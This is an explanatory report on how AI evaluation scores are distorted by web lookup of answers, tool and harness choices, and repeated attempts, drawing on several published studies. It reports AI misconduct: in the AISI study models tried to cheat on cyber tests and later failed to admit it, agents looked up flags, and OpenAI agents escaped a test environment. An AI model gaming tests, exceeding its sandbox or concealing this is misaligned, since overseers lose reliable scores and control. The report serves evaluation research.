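That share is calculated across all the models, so it shows little about how much looked-up answers raised any one model's score. If four cases make up 0.3% of the transcripts, there were roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them from models that never succeeded this way. Three looked-up solutions would account for 7.5 points of GPT-5's score if it attempted each task once, but less than one point if it attempted each task ten times. The number of attempts varied between models. CAISI collected the transcripts for other purposes, and its reviewers may have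 missed cases, so it cautions against reading the counts as absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model in the Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the task description, and none of the guesses were right.

### Search agents and copies of the test

Web search exposes ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks to the same problem. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts. The headline figure of about 3% therefore fits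 HLE better than the other two benchmarks.

The researchers at Scale AI then blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the affected questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on a whole HLE score is about half a point by the formula L = e(q − p) (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5).

The half-point figure covers lookup on only one website. Han and colleagues also tried allowing only pages dated before each benchmark's release, which lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA further. The excluded pages may have contained copies and discussions of the questions, or just useful recent information. Switching search off had a much larger effect and cut Sonar Deep Research's HLE score to about a third. GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, presumably because the models could answer most of the questions without search.

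Their detector checked only web addresses, so it missed answers on other sites. It also couldn't tell a page with the answers from one that only named the benchmark. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to read the retrieved pages. On one benchmark with human-labelled cases, the model found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. The table shows the results for Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The shares are calculated from the counts reported in the paper.

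| Benchmark | Questions | Agent found the answer | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (longer half) | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects (longer half) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

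Search helped most on MedMCQA, where the agent found the most answers. But it also added 12 points on MedXpertQA, where the agent found answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Most of that gain must have come from something else, such as ordinary medical sources or leaks the detector missed.

Even on MedMCQA, lookup accounts for only part of the gain. The agent got about 95% of questions right when it found a posted answer and about 85% when it didn't. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, lookup added about 2.5 points to the score. It may have added more, because an agent that can't answer a question is likely to search longer and so has more chances to find a posted answer.

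Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on the HLE questions. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which the search results included no suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points. Chance or a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions could explain the rest.

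### When a found answer changes the score

An agent may find an answer it would have worked out anyway. Wang and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, and for 60 of them it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so finding the answers can't have raised its score much.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, planted answers in sources to measure how far agents rely on the answers they find. They gave three small open models 135 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each model answered each question under three conditions. In the first, it had only the ordinary sources. In the second, one source included an extra sentence with the correct answer. In the third, that sentence instead gave a wrong answer of the same type and similar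 length. They included the third condition because any extra material might change what a model does.

The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer planted than with the wrong one. This gap combines the benefit of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one, so it overstates the benefit if the wrong answers misled the models. Planting the correct answers also reversed the order of two models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller Qwen2.5-14B with the ordinary sources, but 0.6 points lower with the correct answers planted. The smaller model gained more from them, so the L terms did not cancel.

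In another version of the experiment, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, neither of which was enough by itself. The two models they tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher when the planted answer was correct than when it was wrong. But a detector that looked for a single source containing both the question's words and the model's answer no longer worked. A transcript reviewer who looks only for a page with the full solution could miss such cases too. Because the researchers planted the answers, the experiment doesn't show how often agents find answers in practice.

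### Rule-breaking in British cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time. CyberScoop, a security news site, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

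In these figures, AISI counts any attempt to act outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not it worked. Searching the internet for solutions was one of the common forms, but the figures also include attacks on systems that aren't the target, so they are not rates of answer lookup. AISI describes them as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

More capable models did not try to cheat more often. This is compatible with CAISI's finding that only the newer models succeeded in looking up flags, because a weaker model may try just as often and fail.

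AISI also tested two ways of catching the behaviour that take less work than reading transcripts by hand, but neither was reliable. When asked, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, though reviewers may have missed some cases.

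### Closing the routes

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the test from the network. This stops web lookup as long as the isolation holds, but it leaves any answers in the test environment and may deprive the agent of software it needs to download. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and reached another organisation's systems. *Benchmark Contamination* therefore recommends monitoring the boundary separately from the model's transcript.

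Cleaning the environment removes the answers that an offline agent could reach. An evaluator can search every file for the exact flag before the test starts. This search would probably have caught the string in the Cybench configuration file, but it would miss a solution written in a different form.

A blocklist keeps the web available except for sites known to contain answers, so it misses any copies the evaluator doesn't know about. HLE and GPQA require users to request access on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues found that other people had uploaded open copies, sometimes after removing the canary string that would have identified them. Blocking all of Hugging Face would still leave papers, blogs and forums accessible.

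Date filters are another way to allow search while excluding the answer, especially in tests that ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked the filters of two search engines in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Pages that directly revealed the outcome got through for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.10 with the leaked pages and 0.24 without them. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25, so the leak made a model that was barely better than that baseline look skilful.

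Evaluators can also tell the model not to look up answers. Hamin and Edelman recommend clear rules in the task prompt, partly because vague ones penalise models that keep to the spirit of the task. *Benchmark Contamination* doesn't accept such instructions as a control, because they work only if the model being tested obeys them. AISI's results support that view, since the models it tested sometimes broke explicit rules.

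Someone always has to review the transcripts. Outsiders often can't, because commercial research agents tend to provide a summary and a list of pages visited but not the full search record.

### What to do with a looked-up answer

When a reviewer finds that the model looked up an answer, the evaluator can mark the answer wrong or run the item again with the source blocked. This choice can matter more than the lookup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records both approaches. It includes a blocklist for HLE and reports that a better detector later flagged three more cases of cheating on that benchmark, lowering the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

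The same improvement led to corrections on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong in its best single-agent result, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, the detector flagged 11 answers. Anthropic reran those questions with the sources blocked, and the system got 8 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

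When a model looks up more of the answers, marking all those items wrong can make its score implausibly low. On MedMCQA, this would cut the Tongyi agent's score from about 87% to 64%, well below the 72.5% it achieved without search. The 64% is therefore a very cautious lower bound and a poor estimate of ability. Rerunning the items is better, provided the blocklist covers every copy and evaluators discard the first, assisted attempt.

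### The case for testing with the web on

Many of these remedies make the tested system less like the one people use, which can look up documentation for a programmer or published attack code for a criminal. A score from a test without internet access may be far too low, as Sonar Deep Research's threefold gain from search on HLE suggests. When an evaluation is used to claim that a system can't do something dangerous, underestimating its ability is a more serious error than counting a few looked-up answers.

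AISI allowed internet access in its cyber tests to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, according to its August 2026 *Incident Report*. After some agents took unsanctioned actions online, AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

The objection is a good reason to allow web access during the test, but not access to the answer key. CAISI's definition of lookup separates the two because it covers only information that would not be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. A doctor with a new patient can consult textbooks and journals, but no website lists that patient's symptoms next to the correct diagnosis. An agent that finds the posted answer to an exam question has used a resource it would not have when helping that doctor.

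Some real tasks do have posted solutions, however. An attacker who targets servers with a well-known vulnerability may need only to find a published exploit and run it. Lookup is then a legitimate part of the capability, but posted solutions may be more common for benchmark items than for real tasks, which would inflate the score. Suppose a system solves 50% of tasks without a posted solution and 95% of tasks with one. It would score about 61% on a benchmark where 24% of items have posted solutions. If only 5% of real tasks have them, it would solve about 52% of real tasks.

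An evaluator can let a system search the live internet without finding the answers by writing new test items, at least until someone posts the solutions. Wang and colleagues prefer to have every system search the same closed collection of sources. This makes comparisons fairer, but it does not test the quality of a product's own search engine, which matters to a buyer.

An evaluator who can do neither can run the test with and without the web and report both scores. The score without the web is a lower bound on what the system could do on new tasks with web access, if the items weren't in the training data and search does no harm on balance. The score with the web is an upper bound, if nothing else held the system back. For the Tongyi agent on MedMCQA, the bounds are 72.5% and 87.3%. They are too far apart to rank systems with similar scores, but they may be enough to show that a system is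 above or below some threshold.

### When looking things up is the skill

A research assistant's main job is to find information. Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for that purpose, such as BrowseComp, rather than on general knowledge tests. But Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores because finding a published copy of the answers is not the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

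A high score on a search benchmark may also exaggerate how well a model searches, because the model may have learned the answers in training. LiveBrowseComp, a 2026 benchmark, uses only facts from the previous 90 days to prevent this. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model tested scored below 2% on it without tools. With tools, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Harder questions probably don't explain the difference, since human testers took about as long on both benchmarks and solved a similar share of the tasks. Any gaps in search engines' coverage of very recent pages would have affected the human testers too.

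## The tools and software the model is given

Besides allowing web search, an evaluator may let a model run code, keep notes or try again after an error. Withholding a tool usually increases W, the shortfall in the score. Supplying a tool can also make the score misleading if the tool does the work the test was meant to measure.

### A physics exam with and without code

Suppose an exam has 100 physics problems, each of which requires the right method followed by a long calculation. In a closed-book test, without tools, a model that chooses the right method with probability m and then calculates correctly with probability c has an expected score of m × c. With code execution, it can write a short program to do the calculation. If the program works with probability k, the expected score is m × k. The table shows two invented models.

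| Model | Right method (m) | Correct calculation unaided (c) | Correct calculation with code (k) | Closed-book score | Score with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 95% | 40% | 76% |
| B | 60% | 90% | 95% | 54% | 57% |

The closed-book result is evidence that B solves more of these problems unaided, and the result with code is evidence that A would be more useful to an engineer who lets it run programs. With code, A should score at least the 40% it scored closed-book, unless the tool distracts it. But that 40% is poor evidence that A doesn't know the physics, because A chose the right method for 80 problems and got half of them wrong through arithmetic errors.

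Code execution can also change which skill a problem tests. If a question asks how many whole numbers below a million are divisible by the sum of their digits, a short program can check every number almost instantly. A correct answer then shows that the system can write a loop, not that it can reason about divisibility. An evaluator who wants to measure mathematical reasoning has to withhold the tool or choose problems that exhaustive search can't solve.

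### Tools on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers often report two scores on HLE, one with tools and one without. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The tools included web search, web page retrieval and code execution. The harness also replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary every 50,000 tokens and let the model use up to 3 million tokens per question. The 7.9-point gain reflects the combined effect of the tools and the harness, so it doesn't show how much search or code execution contributed.

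A newer model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V4-Pro-0813, gained more from tools. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* lists DeepSeek's own figures as 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, and notes that DeepSeek did not specify the tools. Mythos Preview's lead over it shrinks from 14.1 points to 4.7 when both have tools. DeepSeek's model had more wrong answers to correct, but this doesn't fully explain its larger net gain, which equals 30% of the questions it missed without tools, compared with 18% for Mythos Preview. It may use tools better, have had better tools, or have found more leaked answers. Only a test with the same tools and blocklist for both models could separate these explanations.

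HLE probably understates how much search helps with expert questions in general. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the exam's makers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, then removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. The exam therefore contains few of the questions on which search would help most, at least for the early-2025 models they used for the check.

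### How the model sees and acts

A harness translates between the model's text and whatever the model has to operate. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of ARC Prize's benchmark, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. Human testers press buttons, while a model receives each frame as text and replies with an action. ARC Prize accepts either free text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply containing exactly one action. One type of action also needs two coordinates between 0 and 63. A model that understands the game but miscounts a column sends the wrong move, and the score doesn't distinguish that mistake from a failure to understand.

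Some harnesses let the model build its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra could run code in a harness called PRO-LONG. The model wrote programs that read the board, searched for routes and checked its predictions against what happened. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

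Models also differ in how much they use the same tools. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness on 161 questions about scientific images, with code execution and image-inspection tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. A large number of tool calls therefore doesn't show that a model benefits much from its tools. To measure the benefit, an evaluator has to also run the same model without them.

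### What the harness lets the model remember

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task produces more text than fits. The harness can delete the oldest messages, replace them with a summary or let the model keep notes. Many models also write private reasoning before each reply, which the harness can keep for later turns or discard.

These choices can affect scores very strongly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the games. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. At each turn, Sol had a record of its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

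OpenAI then ran the public games with the reasoning retained and compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The score measures how efficiently a player completes the levels compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two changes, so either may account for most of the gain.

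Context management also affects measurements of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks) when the harness used compaction. Testing without compaction would have made the model look less dangerous than it is. The same document cites a result from HAL, a project that evaluates agents. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the computations in published research, switching the harness to Anthropic's Claude Code changed both the scores and the cost.

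The summary produced by compaction can leave out why an earlier attempt failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces an alternative for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which the model keeps notes and can search the earlier conversation. A score obtained with compaction may therefore also understate what the model could do.

### Retries and error handling

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and each succeeds with probability 97%. If the harness ends the run at the first failure, the model finishes 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, of the time. If the harness instead reports each failure and allows one retry, both attempts at a step fail only 0.09% of the time, so the model finishes about 97% of the time. This assumes that the model notices each failure, that the failure does no lasting damage and that the second attempt is as likely to work as the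 first. When a step fails because the model misunderstands the task, a retry will probably fail too.

Some harnesses retry a step after a connection error, which mostly removes a fault unrelated to ability. Others use feedback to improve the answer itself. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises a program for one task using feedback, the defining theme of that year's competition. Some entrants built their loops around commercial models. Whether the resulting score supports a claim about practical use depends on whether the feedback would be available in real work, as a programmer's own tests would be but a signal from the benchmark's hidden grader would not.

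### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, this harness preserved private reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize published the scores on the semi-private games for each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

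| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels. At equal effort, changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 points. The differences might be larger on harder games, because the Provider Adapter scores are already close to 100%.

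In the last row, reasoning effort is set to none, so there should be little private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, probably produced most of that gain. Oddly, Astra did better on the standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps it wrote its plans in the visible notes, which that harness keeps, when it could not write them in private. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of these differences may be chance.

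Runs with the Provider Adapter scored higher and also cost less. At maximum effort, the test cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the standard harness. For the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, on the public and semi-private sets, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. This fits OpenAI's account that Sol spent much of its effort repeatedly interpreting the same game.

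ARC Prize and OpenAI draw different conclusions from these results. ARC Prize considers the standard score the right one for comparing models, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence, able to learn any skill a person can, should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. It treats the Provider Adapter score as a measure of what the model can do with its developer's own features. It now reports both scores and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported only the 99.9% score, which it described as saturating the benchmark.

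OpenAI's table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness but not that Sol's was different. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like scores, both from the standard harness, are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still a large improvement, about 55 points instead of 92. When both models had retained reasoning and compaction, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 38.3%, although Astra's score comes from the semi-private games and Sol's from the public ones. Astra is therefore better than Sol at these games under either kind of harness.

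### A shared harness or a tailored one

A shared harness is meant to keep human ingenuity out of the score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize barred custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build task-specific software around it. In tests with Duke University, a handcrafted harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% also indicates that Opus 4.6 could read the game and send valid moves, so the interface did not hold it back.

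That experiment is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no information about any game. Noqta, a company blog, reports that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, makes the same distinction and would prohibit harnesses made to solve the benchmark but permit general settings available to every customer.

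OpenAI objects that the shared harness tests its models under conditions they rarely encounter. OpenAI trains them with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex also retain that reasoning. Someone who wants to know how Codex will perform therefore learns little from a test that erases the model's plans after every move.

Models that share a harness have the same equipment but may still differ in W. If one developer trains its model to put plans in visible notes and another trains its model to keep them in private reasoning, a harness that discards private reasoning hurts the second model more. The two W terms then don't cancel, and part of the difference between the scores reflects how well each model suits the harness.

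With tailored harnesses, each score also reflects the skill and money spent on the software, so a better-funded team may come out ahead with a weaker model. Teams may also be tempted to try several setups and publish the best result, which Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in TNW, call "benchmaxxing". Choosing the harness before seeing any scores removes that temptation but not the difference in funding.

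The fairest comparison would run both models in both kinds of harness. If the same model scores higher in both, the choice of harness doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking reverses, as it did for the two invented models in the physics exam, the evaluator can say only which model is better in each harness.

### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook says that both kinds of harness have a use, and the table summarises which one it requires for each kind of claim.

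| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can complete a type of task when the setup draws out its best performance | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, effort, cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed use |
| System A outperforms System B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | All shared conditions, cost and known limitations |
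| A system's safeguards withstand a type of attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | Safeguards tested, attack strategy, harness and effort |

The scheme is sensible, and it follows from the principle that validity is a property of the inference. But OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators apply it. The company sells the context-management features that raise its models' scores, and it suggests its own Codex command-line program as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI built it around its own models, and a competitor's model may perform worse in it. OpenAI's launch table for Astra also fell short of the advice to label comparisons of systems under different optimised setups as such.

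Independent evaluators have reached similar conclusions but put more weight on comparability. ARC Prize states which harness produced each ARC-AGI-3 result, and it disables extra tools such as code execution unless the published configuration includes them. Artificial Analysis uses its own open-source harness for the image questions, so no model developer chose the test conditions.

An evaluator that uses a fixed harness eventually has to replace it. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and uses a small set of standard harnesses for every model. According to OpenAI's playbook, when METR moved its tests to new software and added tasks, it re-evaluated models under the new setup and reported the change. Otherwise readers could have mistaken an improvement in the software for an improvement in the models.

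### Failures that the model did not cause

A claim that a system cannot do something is based on its recorded failures, but some of these are caused by something other than the system. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failed, in which agents had to operate websites or desktop programs. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

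The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of all runs, the agent completed the task but the grader rejected its solution. In the other 4.7%, the task was impossible as given. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) from another.

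Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and these average rates apply to its 60 failures. Then it actually solved about 6.4 of the tasks scored as failures, and about 2.8 were impossible. Its corrected score is 46.4 out of 97.2, or about 48%. A claim that the agent could solve at most 40% of such tasks would understate its ability by about 8 points.

The correction assumes that every recorded success was genuine, but Dong and colleagues did not check this. The rates also vary between benchmarks. Five of the 23 failures on AssistantBench came from broken tasks, while none of the 24 on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, had a wrong verdict. With samples this small, an evaluator can't apply the average rate to another benchmark and has to check the failures there.

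Most broken tools are easy to find if someone looks. Before the test, a person can complete each task in the same environment with the same tools. Afterwards, reviewers can check the transcripts of failed runs for crashes, blocked pages and missing files. A tool may also be broken if the system fails tasks much easier than others it has solved.

### Which failures count

Once the tools work, an evaluator still has to decide which remaining failures show a limit on what the system can do. Early elicitation guidance, from 2024, proposed judging each failure by how easily someone could fix it. If a harness accidentally cuts off the instructions, or the model stops with most of its budget unused, a simple fix works on nearly every task, so the evaluator should make the fix and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a technical concept and no obvious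 change helps, the failure stands, provided the evaluator has first tried to fix such failures on separate practice tasks. Some fixes, such as telling a model to check its work less carefully, help on one task and do harm on another. In these cases, evaluators could either correct the failure or let it stand. The guidance was presented as informed guesswork and had not been tested in a full evaluation.

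The playbook reflects a more recent approach, in which the evaluator starts with the tools a capable user would have. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, because users are likely to rely on it. Under the playbook, a measurement has failed if an avoidable flaw in the harness keeps a system from performing as well as it can.

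In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 did not have CB-2 capabilities, its term for capabilities related to the synthesis of novel chemical and biological weapons. It cited weaknesses that it had already considered enough to rule out these capabilities in an earlier model, and that Opus 5.5 still had. The conclusion depends on whether better tools or a more attentive user could compensate for those weaknesses.

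In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's assessment of that model. Opus 5 had failed some experiments partly because it wasted time, including eight idle hours in a 24-hour study with a $10,000 budget. Mowshowitz argued that any smart user would have stepped in, so the failures did not show what such a user could get from the model. His argument is persuasive for idling, which a harness can detect with a timer, but less so for mistakes that the user would not recognise.

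Both kinds of failure appeared in a later exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on biological tasks. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes significant operational problems that came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. It also describes subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Better software would probably remove many of the operational problems. The errors of judgement are stronger evidence of a limit in the model's capability, because a team would need considerable expertise to correct them.

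### Tools that arrive after the test

A test that uses the best available tools can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues argued that additions such as tools and better prompts can improve a finished model considerably without expensive retraining. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, later reported 99.95% for the same model, with every level completed. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

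These figures call for caution because Strands Agents reported its own result, and the two scores probably come from different games, since ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games to itself. A builder who can study the public games can also adapt a harness to them, as the hand-crafted harness for Opus 4.6 showed. But if the result holds up, the claim that Opus 5 could not solve most of these games was true only in the standard harness. Astra was well ahead of Opus 5 in that harness, but when both models score nearly 100% in tailored ones, the benchmark can no longer show which is better.

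Later improvements in tools affect a claim that a model cannot do something much more than a claim that it can. If a system solved a problem in July, a better harness released in September does not change that. But a developer who decided in July that a model was safe because it failed a test has to consider what people will build around it for as long as they can use it, which is indefinitely if the developer has published its parameters. OpenAI's playbook calls for testing with the tools that a capable user would reasonably use, which covers tools available at the time of the test but not later ones.

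Some of these improvements come from the developer. OpenAI released the new note-keeping method for Codex as an experimental option and said it would become the default for Astra within weeks. An evaluator who tested Astra in Codex on launch day would soon have had results for a setup that most users no longer had. Repeating the full evaluation after every change would be expensive, but rerunning the tasks that the system narrowly failed would show whether the earlier conclusion still held.

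## Larger budgets and longer tasks than those tested

Users may spend more on each task than the evaluator did, or give the system longer tasks. A claim about the results they will get therefore assumes that the evaluator's budget matched theirs and that results on the tested tasks carry over to longer ones. An evaluator can check the first assumption by spending more, but checking the second requires long tasks, which are scarce and expensive to make.

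### Success in k attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to try again. If a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success, known as pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 99% chance in 100.

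The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c succeeded. Putting c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator instead considers every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and counts the share with at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 126 leave out the successful one, so the estimate is 50%. The simpler method gives 41%. The estimator works only if k is no larger than n, so it can't estimate pass@100 from ten attempts.

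### The same average, different items

Evaluators usually publish an average success rate over all items, which doesn't determine how much repeated attempts will help. The table compares two invented systems that both average 5% on one attempt. One has a 5% chance of solving each item, while the other has a 10% chance on half the items and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per item | Every item at 5% | Half at 10%, half at zero |
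|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 43.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

After five attempts, the systems' scores are still only two points apart, a gap too small to distinguish from chance on a benchmark of ordinary size. After 100 attempts, one system has solved almost every task and the other has solved half.

Success rates vary widely between real tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks it always failed are beyond its ability, more attempts would not raise the share of tasks it can solve much above two thirds.

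METR makes only six attempts at each task, and six failures are weak evidence that a system cannot do the task. After n straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 39% for six failures. Showing with the same confidence that a system has less than a 3% chance of success on a task takes about 100 failures in a row.

### Recognising a success

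Pass@k counts an item as solved if any attempt was right, so it describes what a user gets only if the user can tell which attempt that was. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked, but a patient given 20 different diagnoses can't tell which is correct, and picking one at random has the same chance of being right as a single attempt.

Imperfect checking limits the benefit too. Suppose a user accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and stops at the first answer they accept. That answer is right with probability

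p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p is 5% and the user accepts 10% of wrong answers, the answer they end up with is right only 34% of the time, however many attempts they allow. If they accept 1% of wrong answers, it is right 84% of the time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study for AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how feedback affects the gains from resubmitting answers. They let six models submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they only acknowledged the answer. On HLE, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

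Even the gains without feedback are optimistic, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, so models didn't have to identify which one was right. When they scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The feedback condition suits tasks like hacking or programming, where a user can test each attempt, but it suits HLE poorly, because giving that feedback requires already having the answers.

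### Scores as a curve over the budget

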